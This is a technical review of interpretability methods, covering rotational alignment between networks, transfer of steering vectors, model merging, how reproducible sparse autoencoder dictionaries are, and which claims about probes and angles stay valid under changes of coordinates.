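Researchers often compare two networks by training a dictionary on each and matching entries whose directions have a high cosine. McCann did this without any rotation for independently trained copies of Pythia-70m. In the middle layers, at least 99% of entries had a match with a cosine above 0.5, and the average cosine was above 0.9. But a dictionary from one copy usually failed on another copy's activations, so the cosines did not predict whether it would transfer. McCann attributes this failure to the encoder reading from a rotated frame, even though the decoder directions agree.

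That explanation is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. If one network's directions are randomly rotated copies of the other's, a direction and its counterpart should have a cosine of about 0.04 in 512 dimensions. Even the best of 4,096 unrelated directions would typically have a cosine below 0.2. One possibility to check is whether the dictionaries started from the same random values and many entries hardly moved during training. They would then match whatever the networks had learned. (Two dictionaries trained on the same network need not match either, for reasons that have nothing to do with rotation.)

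Raw cosines between directions in different networks are meaningless because of the residual stream's rotational symmetry. Rotating one network's stream changes the cosines between the two networks' directions but not the cosines within either network. A sound comparison therefore uses cosines within each network or first fits a map between the two.

### Steering vectors and components

McCann also claims in the abstract that a Procrustes rotation transfers steering vectors, but the reported experiments apply the vectors without rotating them. McCann built vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers in one copy of Pythia-70m and added them to the other copies, whose outputs changed 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original copy's. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but the experiments measure KL divergence, which gives the size of a change in the output probabilities and not its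 direction. A failure without rotation is consistent with the claim in the abstract but does not show that rotated vectors would work.

There is evidence that the bracket networks differ by more than an architectural symmetry. In one set, the networks shared frozen input and output weights and behaved almost identically. McCann searched for the reordering of heads and neurons, the scale factors and the rotations that would bring their other weights closest together. Large differences remained, and the error in the worst-matched weight matrix was about 280 times the threshold for a match. The search may have missed a better alignment. But if the networks differed only by a symmetry, disabling matching components would have the same effect in each network. When single components were disabled, the effects in one network correlated only moderately with those in another, at between 0.52 and 0.69.

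McCann, the sole author, tested models with at most 71 million parameters and leaves tests on models above 10 billion to future work. The results support the claim that a rotation aligns the overall geometry of these streams much better than no correction does, but not that the networks are the same apart from a rotation.

### Rotation against a general linear map

Murphy and Brostow study larger models and test rotated vectors directly. For each word, they compute the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word, at the current position or a later one. This direction is Jᵀu, where u is the word's unembedding vector and J is the Jacobian averaged over many texts. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes how the model's final vector responds to small changes at the chosen layer.

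Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation from one language model's directions to another's on 6,000 words, then tested it on 300 other words. They compared it with ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large entries, which can stretch and shear as well as rotate. A vector that steers a model towards "dog" should also promote "puppy" more than "carburetor", so they measured how well the side effects of a transferred vector correlate with those of the receiving model's own vector.

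They also transferred vectors from language models to Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images; SDXL, which generates images; and classifiers trained on labelled photographs, without any text.

| Transfer | Measure | Rotation | Ridge | Receiver's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between language models, middle layers | Correlation of side effects | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Between language models, late layers | Correlation of side effects | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1 |
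| Language model to Qwen3-VL | Names the new object | 87% | 84% | 99% |
| Language model to SDXL | Draws the new object | 55% | 66% | 89% |
| Language model to image classifier | Rise in the class's score (nats) | 3.10 | 3.68 | 13.5 |
| Image classifier to language model | Rise in the word's score (nats) | 3.11 | 3.66 | 15.7 |

The rotation achieved about 92% of ridge regression's correlation across 56 pairings of language models from different families. Rescaling each model's activation space using only that model's own covariance before fitting the rotation removed most of ridge regression's advantage, raising the correlations to 0.84 and 0.77. The models' angles therefore agree fairly well, and a pure rotation falls short mostly because the models differ in how much their activations vary along each direction.

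Even where the rotation steers nearly as well as ridge, most of the steering effect may not transfer. Between language models and image classifiers, the rotation achieved about 85% of ridge's effect but only 20% to 23% of the effect of the receiver's own vector. Ridge is also a weak baseline in some of these cases. With a strong penalty, it approaches a multiple of YᵀX, the matrix from which the Procrustes rotation is computed, and Murphy and Brostow's procedure selected such a penalty for transfer from classifiers to language models. For Qwen3-VL, the rotation's small lead depends on using a different steering strength for each method. At the strength chosen for ridge, ridge led 85% to 72%.

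A further experiment is closer to how people usually make steering vectors. Murphy and Brostow computed vectors for seven character traits from the replies of instruction-tuned models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They transferred these vectors between models with a rotation fitted only to the activations of single words. On average, a transferred vector had 57% of the effect of the receiving model's own vector, with a 95% interval from 38% to 78%. This is the kind of evidence McCann's steering experiments lack, although it comes from only four models.

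The agreement also depends on what the models learned to predict. The activations of image networks trained without labels aligned with those of language models, but the image networks' output-related directions did not, even after Murphy and Brostow added a classifier on top. We therefore can't assume that a rotation that aligns activations will also transfer steering vectors.

### Rotating weights before merging models

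Model merging is a practical test of alignment. The simplest method averages the weights of two networks, which works badly if they store similar computations in different coordinates. Zhang and colleagues therefore first reorder the MLP neurons of one model and rotate the coordinates inside its attention heads to bring its weights as close as possible to the other's. The attention step is a Procrustes problem with weights in place of activations, so it also has an exact solution. Neither change affects the model's function in the architecture they consider. They report better merged models on language and vision tasks.

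*Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* applies the idea to newer models with 8 billion parameters. The researchers subtracted the weights of Llama-3.1-Instruct from those of Nemotron-Nano, a reasoning model built on it, and added the difference to a third model, Tulu3. Before adding it, they aligned Tulu3 to Llama-3.1-Instruct by comparing either weights or activations.

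| Benchmark | Tulu3 | Difference added, no alignment | Aligned by weights | Aligned by activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 39.6% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 85.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 16.1% | 58.8% | 57.5% | 57.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 4.6% | 55.9% | 61.2% | 56.7% |

Most of the improvement came without alignment, and adding alignment helped on some tests and hurt on others. This is a weak test of whether independently trained networks can be aligned, because Tulu3 and Llama-3.1-Instruct come from the same base model, so their coordinates did not have to diverge. The method's formula also permits any rotation of queries and keys, but Llama models use RoPE, which allows only rotations within each rotary plane, so a fitted rotation that mixed planes would change what Tulu3 computes.

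### What equal outputs imply about the last layer

Identifiability theorems describe how much of a network's internal representation its outputs determine. Murphy and Brostow cite results by Roeder and colleagues (2021) and Reizinger and colleagues (2025) for models trained to predict tokens or classes. The outputs of such models can determine the representation only up to an invertible linear map.

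Let f(x) be the d-dimensional vector that enters a model's unembedding after text x, and let g(y) be the unembedding vector of token y. The score of y before the softmax is f(x)·g(y). Suppose a second model, with vectors f′ and g′ of the same dimension, gives the same probabilities for every text and token.

1. The logarithm of the ratio of two tokens' probabilities is the difference between their scores. For any token y and a fixed reference token y₀, f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) therefore equals f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)).
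2. Choose d tokens whose differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent. Put these differences into the rows of a matrix L, and the second model's differences for the same tokens into L′. Then Lf(x) = L′f′(x).
3. L has an inverse, so f(x) = Af′(x), where A = L⁻¹L′ is the same matrix for every text.
4. If the vectors f(x) for different texts span all d dimensions, A is invertible.

Steps 2 and 4 contain the diversity conditions, which require both the tokens and the texts to vary in every dimension. In a model with tens of thousands of tokens and a few thousand dimensions, many different sets of tokens could meet the first condition.

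The result is narrower if both models end with RMSNorm. Once we fold the gains into the unembedding, f(x) and f′(x) have length √d, apart from the effect of the small constant in the normaliser. A must then preserve the length of every f′(x), and if these vectors are varied enough, only a rotation or reflection can do that. Equal outputs would therefore fix the angles between vectors at the last layer, but not at earlier layers, because two networks can compute the same final vectors in different ways.

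### Nearly equal outputs with different representations

Separately trained networks have similar outputs at best, and the theorem does not directly extend to that case. Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2025 that two models can have almost the same output probabilities, as measured by KL divergence, and still have very dissimilar representations.

For example, in a classifier with four classes and a two-dimensional last layer, each class could have an unembedding vector of length 1 that points in the same direction as the last-layer vector for images of that class.

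| Image | Final vector in model 1 | Final vector in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Dog | (0, 10) | (−10, 0) |
| Car | (−10, 0) | (0, 10) |
| Ship | (0, −10) | (0, −10) |

In both models, the correct class has a score of 10, two others have 0 and the last has −10. Both therefore give the correct class a probability of about 99.99% on every image, and the KL divergence between their outputs is only about 0.0005 nats. But no linear map turns one set of final vectors into the other, because a linear map keeps opposite vectors opposite, and cat and car are opposite in model 1 but at a right angle in model 2. Doubling the length of every final vector reduces the divergence to about 0.00000004 nats without changing the angles.

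The theorem does not apply because the models assign different probabilities to very unlikely classes. For a picture of a cat, model 1 gives "dog" a probability of about 0.00005 and model 2 about 0.000000002. Step 1 of the proof uses the ratios of all the probabilities, including these small ones, which have almost no effect on the training loss.

Low error alone therefore cannot explain why a rotation works as well as it does between language models. Normalisation cannot explain it either, because it constrains each model separately. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that models trained on different data about the same world learn the same relations among concepts. If two models' directions had exactly the same relative lengths and angles, they could differ only by a rotation and an overall scale. Murphy and Brostow leave tests of this explanation to future work.

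## Sparse autoencoders and the freedom that a sparsity penalty leaves

McCann found that a fitted rotation can map a dictionary of directions from one network to another. But researchers first have to choose the directions, and those who use sparse autoencoders leave this choice to a training objective. We then need to know which symmetries leave the objective unchanged and whether it has only one solution.

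### Activation coordinates and feature coordinates

The encoder takes an activation vector h with n coordinates and computes m feature activations, where m is usually many times larger than n:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

The decoder multiplies each feature activation by a direction and adds the results:

ĥ = z₁d₁ + … + z_m d_m + b_dec

The directions d₁ to d_m are the columns of the decoder matrix W_dec and form the dictionary. In the original design, training minimises the average of

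loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |z_m|)

The first term is the squared Euclidean reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which favours using few features, and λ sets its strength. TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and set all but the k largest feature activations to zero.

Training could lower the penalty without increasing sparsity by shrinking the feature activations and lengthening the directions, so the standard recipe fixes the length of every direction at 1. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that this also removes the rescaling freedom that a ReLU layer would otherwise have.

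Yao and colleagues separate changes to the coordinates of h from changes to the coordinates of z. If an invertible matrix A turns every activation h into Ah, we can replace W_dec by AW_dec, b_dec by Ab_dec and W_enc by W_enc A⁻¹. The encoder then computes the same z, and the error vector becomes A(h − ĥ). A preserves the length of every possible error only if it is orthogonal. If we rotate the residual stream, the rotated dictionary has the same loss as the original, so the loss does not favor the native axes, although Adam can still introduce a preference for them. If we multiply the whole stream by c, the same directions remain optimal as long as we also multiply λ by c.

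We can replace the decoder W_dec by W_dec B and the feature activations z by B⁻¹z for any invertible m × m matrix B without changing the reconstruction. Without a sparsity penalty, the individual directions would therefore be arbitrary. The L1 penalty removes most of this freedom. The vectors z with a penalty of at most 1 form a diamond whose corners lie on the feature axes, and B⁻¹ preserves the penalty only if it maps this diamond to itself. It must then map corners to corners, so it can only reorder features and flip their signs. ReLU also rules out sign flips because it makes every feature activation nonnegative. As in a ReLU layer, a signed quantity therefore usually needs two features, which here have opposite decoder directions.

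### Two features in the plane

Suppose the true features are the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the dictionary contains exactly these two. Rotating the dictionary by 45 degrees gives the entries (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). If we allow negative feature activations for the moment, both dictionaries reconstruct every point in the plane exactly, but with different L1 penalties.

| Activation | True dictionary | Dictionary turned by 45° |
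|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), first feature only | 1 | 1.41 |
| (0, 1), second feature only | 1 | 1.41 |
| (1, 1), both features | 2 | 1.41 |

The turned dictionary needs 0.71 of its first entry and −0.71 of its second to rebuild (1, 0), which raises the sparsity penalty from 1 to 1.41. If activations must be nonnegative, the second entry can't contribute here, and the closest reconstruction is (0.5, 0.5), which leaves an error.

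This preference depends on the data, as the last row shows. For the three activations in the table, the true dictionary has a lower average penalty than the turned one only if exactly one feature is active in more than about 59% of cases. An autoencoder with room for a third entry could also keep the two true directions and add the diagonal, which reduces the penalty for (1, 1) to 1.41 without raising the others. If the two features are "French" and "legal", the dictionary would then have an extra entry for French legal text, even though the network represents it as the sum of the two. The sparsity penalty can therefore pick out directions in a space with no privileged axes, but they are the network's own features only if those features are rarely enough active together.

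### Dictionaries where stretching is possible

A change that stretches some directions more than others also changes which errors add most to the loss. Suppose an autoencoder has no biases and only one dictionary entry, and half the activations are (2, 0) while the other half are (0, 1). An entry along the first axis leaves a squared error of 1 on each (0, 1), and an entry along the second axis leaves a squared error of 4 on each (2, 0), so training should choose the first axis. If we multiply the second coordinate by 4, the error of 1 becomes 16 and the error of 4 stays the same, so training should choose the second axis.

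The architecture permits such a stretch for the keys of an attention head with RoPE, for the vector after a normalisation layer's gain, and for ReLU and SwiGLU neurons. At these points, the best dictionaries for two networks that compute the same function can contain different features. This problem does not arise for the pre-norm residual stream before the gain, or for what a layer adds to that stream (after mean subtraction in LayerNorm models).

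One solution is to whiten the activations, which means multiplying them by a matrix that makes their covariance the identity, so that they vary equally in every direction. The whitened keys of the original and stretched networks differ only by a rotation, so an autoencoder that measures its error on whitened keys would have equivalent best dictionaries in both. But it would give as much weight to directions that the head ignores as to those it uses. The query-weighted distance that Yao and colleagues derived for comparing keys avoids this, provided that we use it to measure both the error and the lengths of the dictionary's directions.

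Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, tested a partial version on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Their autoencoders encoded whitened activations but undid the whitening before measuring the error. For ReLU autoencoders, the accuracy of single-feature probes rose from 0.757 to 0.812, and the explained variance fell from 0.813 to 0.772. Because the error was measured in the original coordinates, the difference must come from the course of training or from how whitening changes the relative lengths of the directions. The choice of coordinates can therefore affect a dictionary even when the error is Euclidean in the original space.

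### When sparsity determines the dictionary

Even with free mixing ruled out, two dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations from unrelated sets of features. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) uses a theorem from sparse coding to say when this cannot happen. The theorem requires the spark condition, which says that no two different sets of feature activations, each with at most k nonzero values, produce the same activation vector. The condition holds exactly when every 2k directions in the dictionary are linearly independent. If two dictionaries meet it and both exactly reconstruct a sufficiently rich set of activations using k features at a time, they are the same up to reordering and rescaling.

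Real autoencoders do not meet these requirements. They leave some reconstruction error, and the number of examples that guarantees uniqueness is k times the square of the number of ways to choose k features from m. For m = 16,384 and k = 64, that is more than 10³⁶⁰. Far fewer examples may be enough in practice, but we cannot tell how many from the theorem.

In a small synthetic test by Song and colleagues, with 16 features in 8 dimensions and 3 active at a time, the directions TopK learned had an average cosine of 0.97 with the true ones after matching, compared with 0.63 for a standard autoencoder with a sparsity penalty. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but three other designs recovered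 almost none. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones. All four designs explained 71% of the variance in that setting, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right directions.

### Training again from another seed

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, but we can train a second autoencoder on the same activations and check whether it learns the same directions. Paulo and Belrose did this for the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. Their two TopK autoencoders had 32,768 entries each and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their initial weights. Paulo and Belrose matched the entries one to one, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. They counted an entry as shared if both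 matchings paired it with the same entry with a cosine of at least 0.7.

Only 42% of the entries were shared, and only 30% for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 entries. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the entries in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. A rotation of the activations cannot explain these differences, because all nine were trained on the same network.

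Some unmatched entries had good explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its closest partner in the other dictionary, with a cosine of about 0.1, responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

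Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2 and measured how often each dictionary entry reappeared across runs. They call an entry stable if at least 95% of the other runs contain a direction whose cosine similarity to it is at least 0.7, and unstable if at most 5% do. All the dictionaries in the table have 16,384 entries. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a separate threshold for each feature.

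| Design | Active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The L1 penalty gives more stable dictionaries than TopK, as Paulo and Belrose also found, although TopK did better in both synthetic tests. Some of L1's advantage comes with worse reconstruction, but the second and third rows have nearly the same explained variance and still differ by about 14 percentage points in stability. A design that recovers known features from artificial data is therefore not necessarily the most reproducible on a language model.

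The unstable entries rarely recur individually, but together they span a subspace that is similar from run to run, so they are not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but an entry for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. The spark condition explains why. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so an activation in that plane has many equally exact descriptions, and which one an autoencoder learns can depend on its initial weights. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that all unstable entries in real models arise this way.

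They also compared the two groups' importance by removing features from the reconstruction. Removing stable features damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

More training helps only up to a point. In the main GPT-2 setting, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens of Gemma-2-2B activations. With 5 million tokens, one design reconstructed the activations almost as well as the reference, but only 2% of its entries met the strict matching rule that Paulo and Belrose used. That share rose to 29% with 50 million tokens. Both percentages may overstate how well independently initialized runs would agree, because two of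 the three matched pairs the paper shows have the same index in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs started from the same initial weights.

### Interpretable features in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether easily explained dictionary features are evidence that the network learned them. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, in some versions keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. A language model then described a sample of features based on the text that activated them and used each description to predict which tokens would activate the feature.

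The scores for trained and random networks overlapped at the largest model size, 6.9 billion parameters, but random networks scored worse than trained ones at smaller sizes. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while features in the random networks mostly kept responding to only one or a few. One explanation Heap and colleagues suggest is that text is already sparse, because any particular word is rare, and a random network preserves much of this structure. A dictionary entry for a single word would then correctly describe the random network's activations without being evidence that the network had learned anything.

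Stability across seeds distinguishes trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a randomly initialised GPT-2, most of the stable entries disappeared, although many features still had good explanations. A researcher who wants to attribute a feature to training should therefore check at least that it recurs in other dictionaries and that a random network does not produce it.

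### Attempts to obtain more reliable dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose found that the share of entries that two runs had in common fell as the dictionaries grew, even though a larger dictionary has room for features that a smaller one misses. The example in the plane suggests that this happens because extra entries can represent combinations of features, and there are far more possible combinations than features.

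Another approach is to change the training objective. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which does not change when the activations are rotated. In TopK autoencoders on Pythia-70M, the share of live entries common to three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. Among features with a valid explanation, steering with a feature's direction produced the expected change in the text in 13.0% of trials, up from 6.3%.

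However, the penalty also eliminated about 90% of the entries. In the steering experiment, the ordinary dictionary had 16,384 live entries and the penalised one had 1,699. By these figures, the number of shared entries rose from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller relative increase than that in the percentage of entries shared. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary autoencoder with about 1,500 entries would learn similar features, but they did not train one.

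Gerasimov and colleagues kept the usual training objective and combined the dictionaries from several runs. They pooled the entries, removed near-duplicates, selected the entries that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It had few unstable entries and explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary, but building it required several training runs.

Song and colleagues argue that good design choices already make consistency attainable, and report a score of 0.80 for TopK on language model activations. Their score is the average absolute cosine between matched entries, so we can't compare it directly with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, which is the share of entries above a threshold. Taking the absolute value also treats opposite directions as the same feature, although an autoencoder with nonnegative activations distinguishes them.

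Whether a feature is unique still matters when changing it has the predicted effect on the model. Such an edit shows that the chosen combination of entries can control the output, but not that the network computes with those entries one by one. To test how much such evidence can support, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose encoder or decoder directions they fixed at random values or allowed to move only a limited distance from a random start. On a test of whether editing features changes one attribute of the model's answer and leaves others alone, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and the ordinary autoencoders 0.72. The scores were also close on explanations (0.87 for the restricted versions and 0.90 for the ordinary ones) and on probes that use a few features (0.69 and 0.72).

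A causal result can still be more stable than the dictionary behind it. *PhysSAE* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to networks that solve physical equations. Matched entries in dictionaries trained from different seeds had an average cosine of only about 0.35, but by one measure, the causal effects were similarly localised across separately trained networks.

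## Which claims about probes, steering vectors and angles survive

A probe, a steering vector and a dictionary entry are all stored as lists of numbers, and researchers call each of them a direction. Yao and colleagues argue that this shared format hides differences in how the lists behave when the coordinates change. They propose that a claim about a representation should specify four things:

1. the group G of changes that count as new descriptions of the same representation
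2. the space M of mathematical objects that the finding concerns, such as vectors, lines through the origin or planes
3. the procedure F that computes the object from activations
4. the property P that the researcher asserts of the object

Consider the claim "in the residual stream at layer 12, the direction for French is perpendicular to the direction for legal text". The object is a pair of lines, the procedure might be a difference of means for each feature, and the property is a right angle. The claim does not specify G, but we need it to know whether the right angle belongs to the representation or only to one way of writing it down.

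Yao and colleagues require that F be equivariant and P invariant under G, and that G include every transformation that function-preserving changes can produce at the reading point. In a pre-norm residual stream, those transformations are rotations, reflections and uniform rescalings, so the claim about French and legal text is admissible. In the keys of a head without RoPE, they include every invertible matrix, so the same claim about keys is inadmissible.

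Without the condition on the architecture, a researcher could make any claim pass by shrinking G until no transformation in it changes the claim. Yao and colleagues therefore measure a claim's strength by the largest group under which it survives. But a very large group can make a comparison between networks trivial. They cite a 2019 result by Kornblith and colleagues that applies when activations have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. If each network's activation vectors are linearly independent, some invertible matrix turns one set into the other. A similarity score that stays the same under every invertible matrix would then be perfect for two unrelated models with 4,096 dimensions compared on 1,000 sentences.

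The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues (2024), is that different models converge on a shared representation of the world. What this means also depends on which transformations we ignore when comparing representations. Yao and colleagues point out that convergence up to an invertible matrix can be nearly trivial on a small sample, while models of different widths generally can't converge in absolute distances. The measures in use mostly test for agreement up to rotation and rescaling, which is a standard between these two.

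### Sorting measurements by the changes they survive

Yao and colleagues check common measurements in this way, and the table summarises their results. CCA (canonical correlation analysis) finds the pairs of linear readouts, one from each network, that correlate most strongly. Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) compares the dot products between one network's representations of the inputs with those from another network.

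| Permitted changes | Measurements that survive |
|---|---|
| Any invertible matrix | Exact rank, span, whether one subspace contains another, CCA |
| Rotation, reflection and uniform rescaling | Cosines, leading principal directions, effective number of dimensions, nearest neighbours, linear CKA |
| Rotation and reflection only | Lengths, distances, steering strength, Procrustes distance, reconstruction error |

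Three ways of counting dimensions show the difference between the rows. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates, each with variance 1. The participation ratio, a common measure of effective dimension, is the square of the sum of the variances divided by the sum of their squares.

| | Original | Both coordinates doubled | First coordinate tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variances | 1 and 1 | 4 and 4 | 9 and 1 |
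| Exact rank | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Participation ratio | 2 | 2 | 1.22 |
| Components with variance above 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

All three groups in the audit also allow a shift, which adds the same vector to every activation. A shift changes the cosine between two raw activations but not the cosine between two mean-centred activations. In a pre-norm stream, the normaliser fixes the origin, so raw cosines are also meaningful there.

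An analysis with several steps must be checked for invariance as a whole. SVCCA, a method for comparing networks, first discards the directions with little variance and then applies CCA. CCA alone gives the same result after any invertible linear transformation, but SVCCA may not, because the transformation can change which directions the first step discards. Suppose two components have variances 100 and 1, and a researcher keeps enough components to explain 99% of the variance. The first is enough, so the second is discarded. If we divide the first coordinate by 10, the variances are equal and both components stay, so CCA receives different data and no later step can restore the invariance.

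### Probes and displacements transform differently

A displacement is a difference between activations, so if an invertible matrix A turns every activation h into Ah, it turns a displacement v into Av. A probe w computes the number w·h from an activation h. To compute the same number from Ah, the probe has to become A⁻ᵀw, because (A⁻ᵀw)·(Ah) = w·h.

The shear that sends (x, y) to (x + y, y) changes a displacement and a probe differently, even if both start as (0, 1). The displacement raises y by one, which also raises x + y by one, so it becomes (1, 1). The probe measures y, which is still the second coordinate, so it stays (0, 1).

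| | Before the shear | After the shear |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement that raises y | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Probe that reads y | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Dot product of probe and displacement | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine between them | 1 | 0.71 |

The dot product, or pairing, of a probe and a displacement is the amount by which the displacement raises the probe's reading. It stays the same under every change of basis, so whether a displacement leaves a probe's reading unchanged is well defined even where angles are not.

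Yao and colleagues prove that the only rule for turning probes into displacements that respects all invertible matrices is the one that always returns zero. A two-dimensional example shows why. Every shear (x, y) → (x + ty, y) leaves the probe (0, 1) unchanged, so it must also leave the corresponding displacement (a, b) unchanged. The shear turns (a, b) into (a + tb, b), so b must be zero. Doubling x also leaves the probe unchanged, but it turns (a, 0) into (2a, 0), so a must be zero too.

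Comparing a probe with a displacement requires an inner product, and the architecture determines whether a fixed one is available. In a head without RoPE, we can shear the keys without changing the model's output if the queries compensate. In any head, we can do the same to the values if the output matrix compensates. RoPE rules out shears within a rotary plane, but we can still scale the planes separately, which changes cosines between keys. The pre-norm residual stream does not allow shears, once we remove the mean in LayerNorm models. It still allows a rotation Q, but Q⁻ᵀ equals Q, so probes and displacements rotate together and the cosine between them is meaningful.

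Steering vectors and probes still change length in opposite ways when we rescale the residual stream. If we double every activation, a steering vector must double to produce the same relative change, but a probe's weights must halve to give the same readings. A researcher who uses the probe's weights as a steering vector would then add half the original vector to activations that are twice as long, which is a quarter of the original relative change. Yao and colleagues mention work by Bhalla and colleagues that adds both steering vectors and probe weights to activations and compares them by cosine. Comparing their directions is sound in the residual stream, but using raw probe weights as a steering vector also requires choosing a scale.

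In a 2023 method for steering models towards true answers, Li and colleagues scaled each probe direction to length 1 and multiplied it by the standard deviation of the activations along it. When the stream doubles, this standard deviation also doubles, so the added vector stays the same size relative to the stream.

How a probe is fitted can also limit what we can claim about it. Many researchers penalise the squared length of the probe's weights to avoid overfitting. Stretching the activations changes how long the weights must be to read the same quantity, so the penalised fit can select a probe that reads a different one. An unpenalised fit with a unique solution doesn't favour short weights, and neither does a difference of means.

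### One feature with two nearly perpendicular vectors

Even when the cosine between a probe and a steering vector is meaningful, it can be a poor test of whether they concern the same feature. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes a feature's representation vector, which the network adds to the activation when the feature is present, from its probe vector, which recovers the feature's value. For accurate linear readout, each probe vector must have a dot product near 1 with its own feature's representation vector and near 0 with those of other features. The representation vectors of different features need not be perpendicular.

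Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) to an activation and "happy" adds (1, 1). These vectors are 45 degrees apart. The probe (1, −1) detects "cat" perfectly, because its dot products with the two vectors are 1 and 0, and the probe (0, 1) detects "happy" perfectly. The "cat" probe is 45 degrees from the "cat" vector. Using the "cat" vector (1, 0) as the probe would give 1 for a happy text that contains no cat.

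A feature's representation and probe vectors can be nearly perpendicular even when the readout works. Garg and colleagues start with nearly perpendicular unit vectors, one for each feature, and two more vectors, a* and b*, that are nearly perpendicular to all of them and to each other. They add λa* to each feature's vector to form its representation vector and λb* to form its probe. With λ = 3, the cosine between a feature's representation and probe vectors is about 0.1, while the cosine between any two features' representation vectors is about 0.9. The readout still works because adding λa* and λb* barely changes the dot products between probes and representation vectors.

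This arrangement needs long vectors. Garg and colleagues prove that if the readout is nearly exact and no representation or probe vector is longer than 1, each feature's representation and probe vectors must nearly coincide, and vectors for different features must be nearly perpendicular. In the example with λ = 3, the vectors have a length of about 3.2. A low cosine between a probe and a steering vector is therefore weak evidence that they concern different features. Taking their dot product, or measuring whether the steering vector raises the probe's reading, tests this more directly.

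The same division applies to the encoder and decoder vectors of a sparse autoencoder. Garg and colleagues argue that neither vector has to be the feature's one true direction.

### Steering strength and projection

The length of a steering vector has no meaning on its own, because we can rescale a pre-norm stream without changing the network's output. Suppose activations at one layer typically have a length of 80. A steering vector of length 8 is 10% as long as a typical activation there, but only 5% as long in an equivalent network whose stream is doubled.

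The ratio of the displacement's length to the typical length of stream vectors survives, so it is a better way to report steering strength. It also allows fairer comparisons between layers, since stream vectors usually grow with depth. If their typical length reaches 400 at a later layer, a perpendicular displacement of length 8 turns the activation by about 1 degree instead of 6.

Published methods scale steering vectors differently. Yao and colleagues report that Contrastive Activation Addition, introduced by Rimsky and colleagues, equalises the lengths of steering vectors across behaviours but not across layers. Activation Addition, from Turner and colleagues, leaves each activation difference at its original length. The same coefficient therefore produces different displacements in the two methods. An unnormalised difference has the advantage of doubling when the stream doubles, so it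 has the same effect in both equivalent networks.

A single vector can also enter two interventions that use different parts of it. Yao and colleagues take their example from a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues, who computed a difference of means and used it both as a displacement and as a line to project out. The arithmetic is easy to follow with an activation h = (3, 4):

| Difference of means r | Add r to h | Project out the line through r |
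|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | (3, 6) | (3, 0) |
| (0, 4) | (3, 8) | (3, 0) |
| (0, −2) | (3, 2) | (3, 0) |

Addition depends on the length and sign of r, while projection depends only on the line r spans. A vector determines its line, but the line doesn't determine a length or a sign. If both interventions change the model's behaviour, each result is evidence for a different claim, one about the vector and the other about the line. Yao and colleagues object to treating both results as evidence about a single object unless one says how the two uses of r are related.

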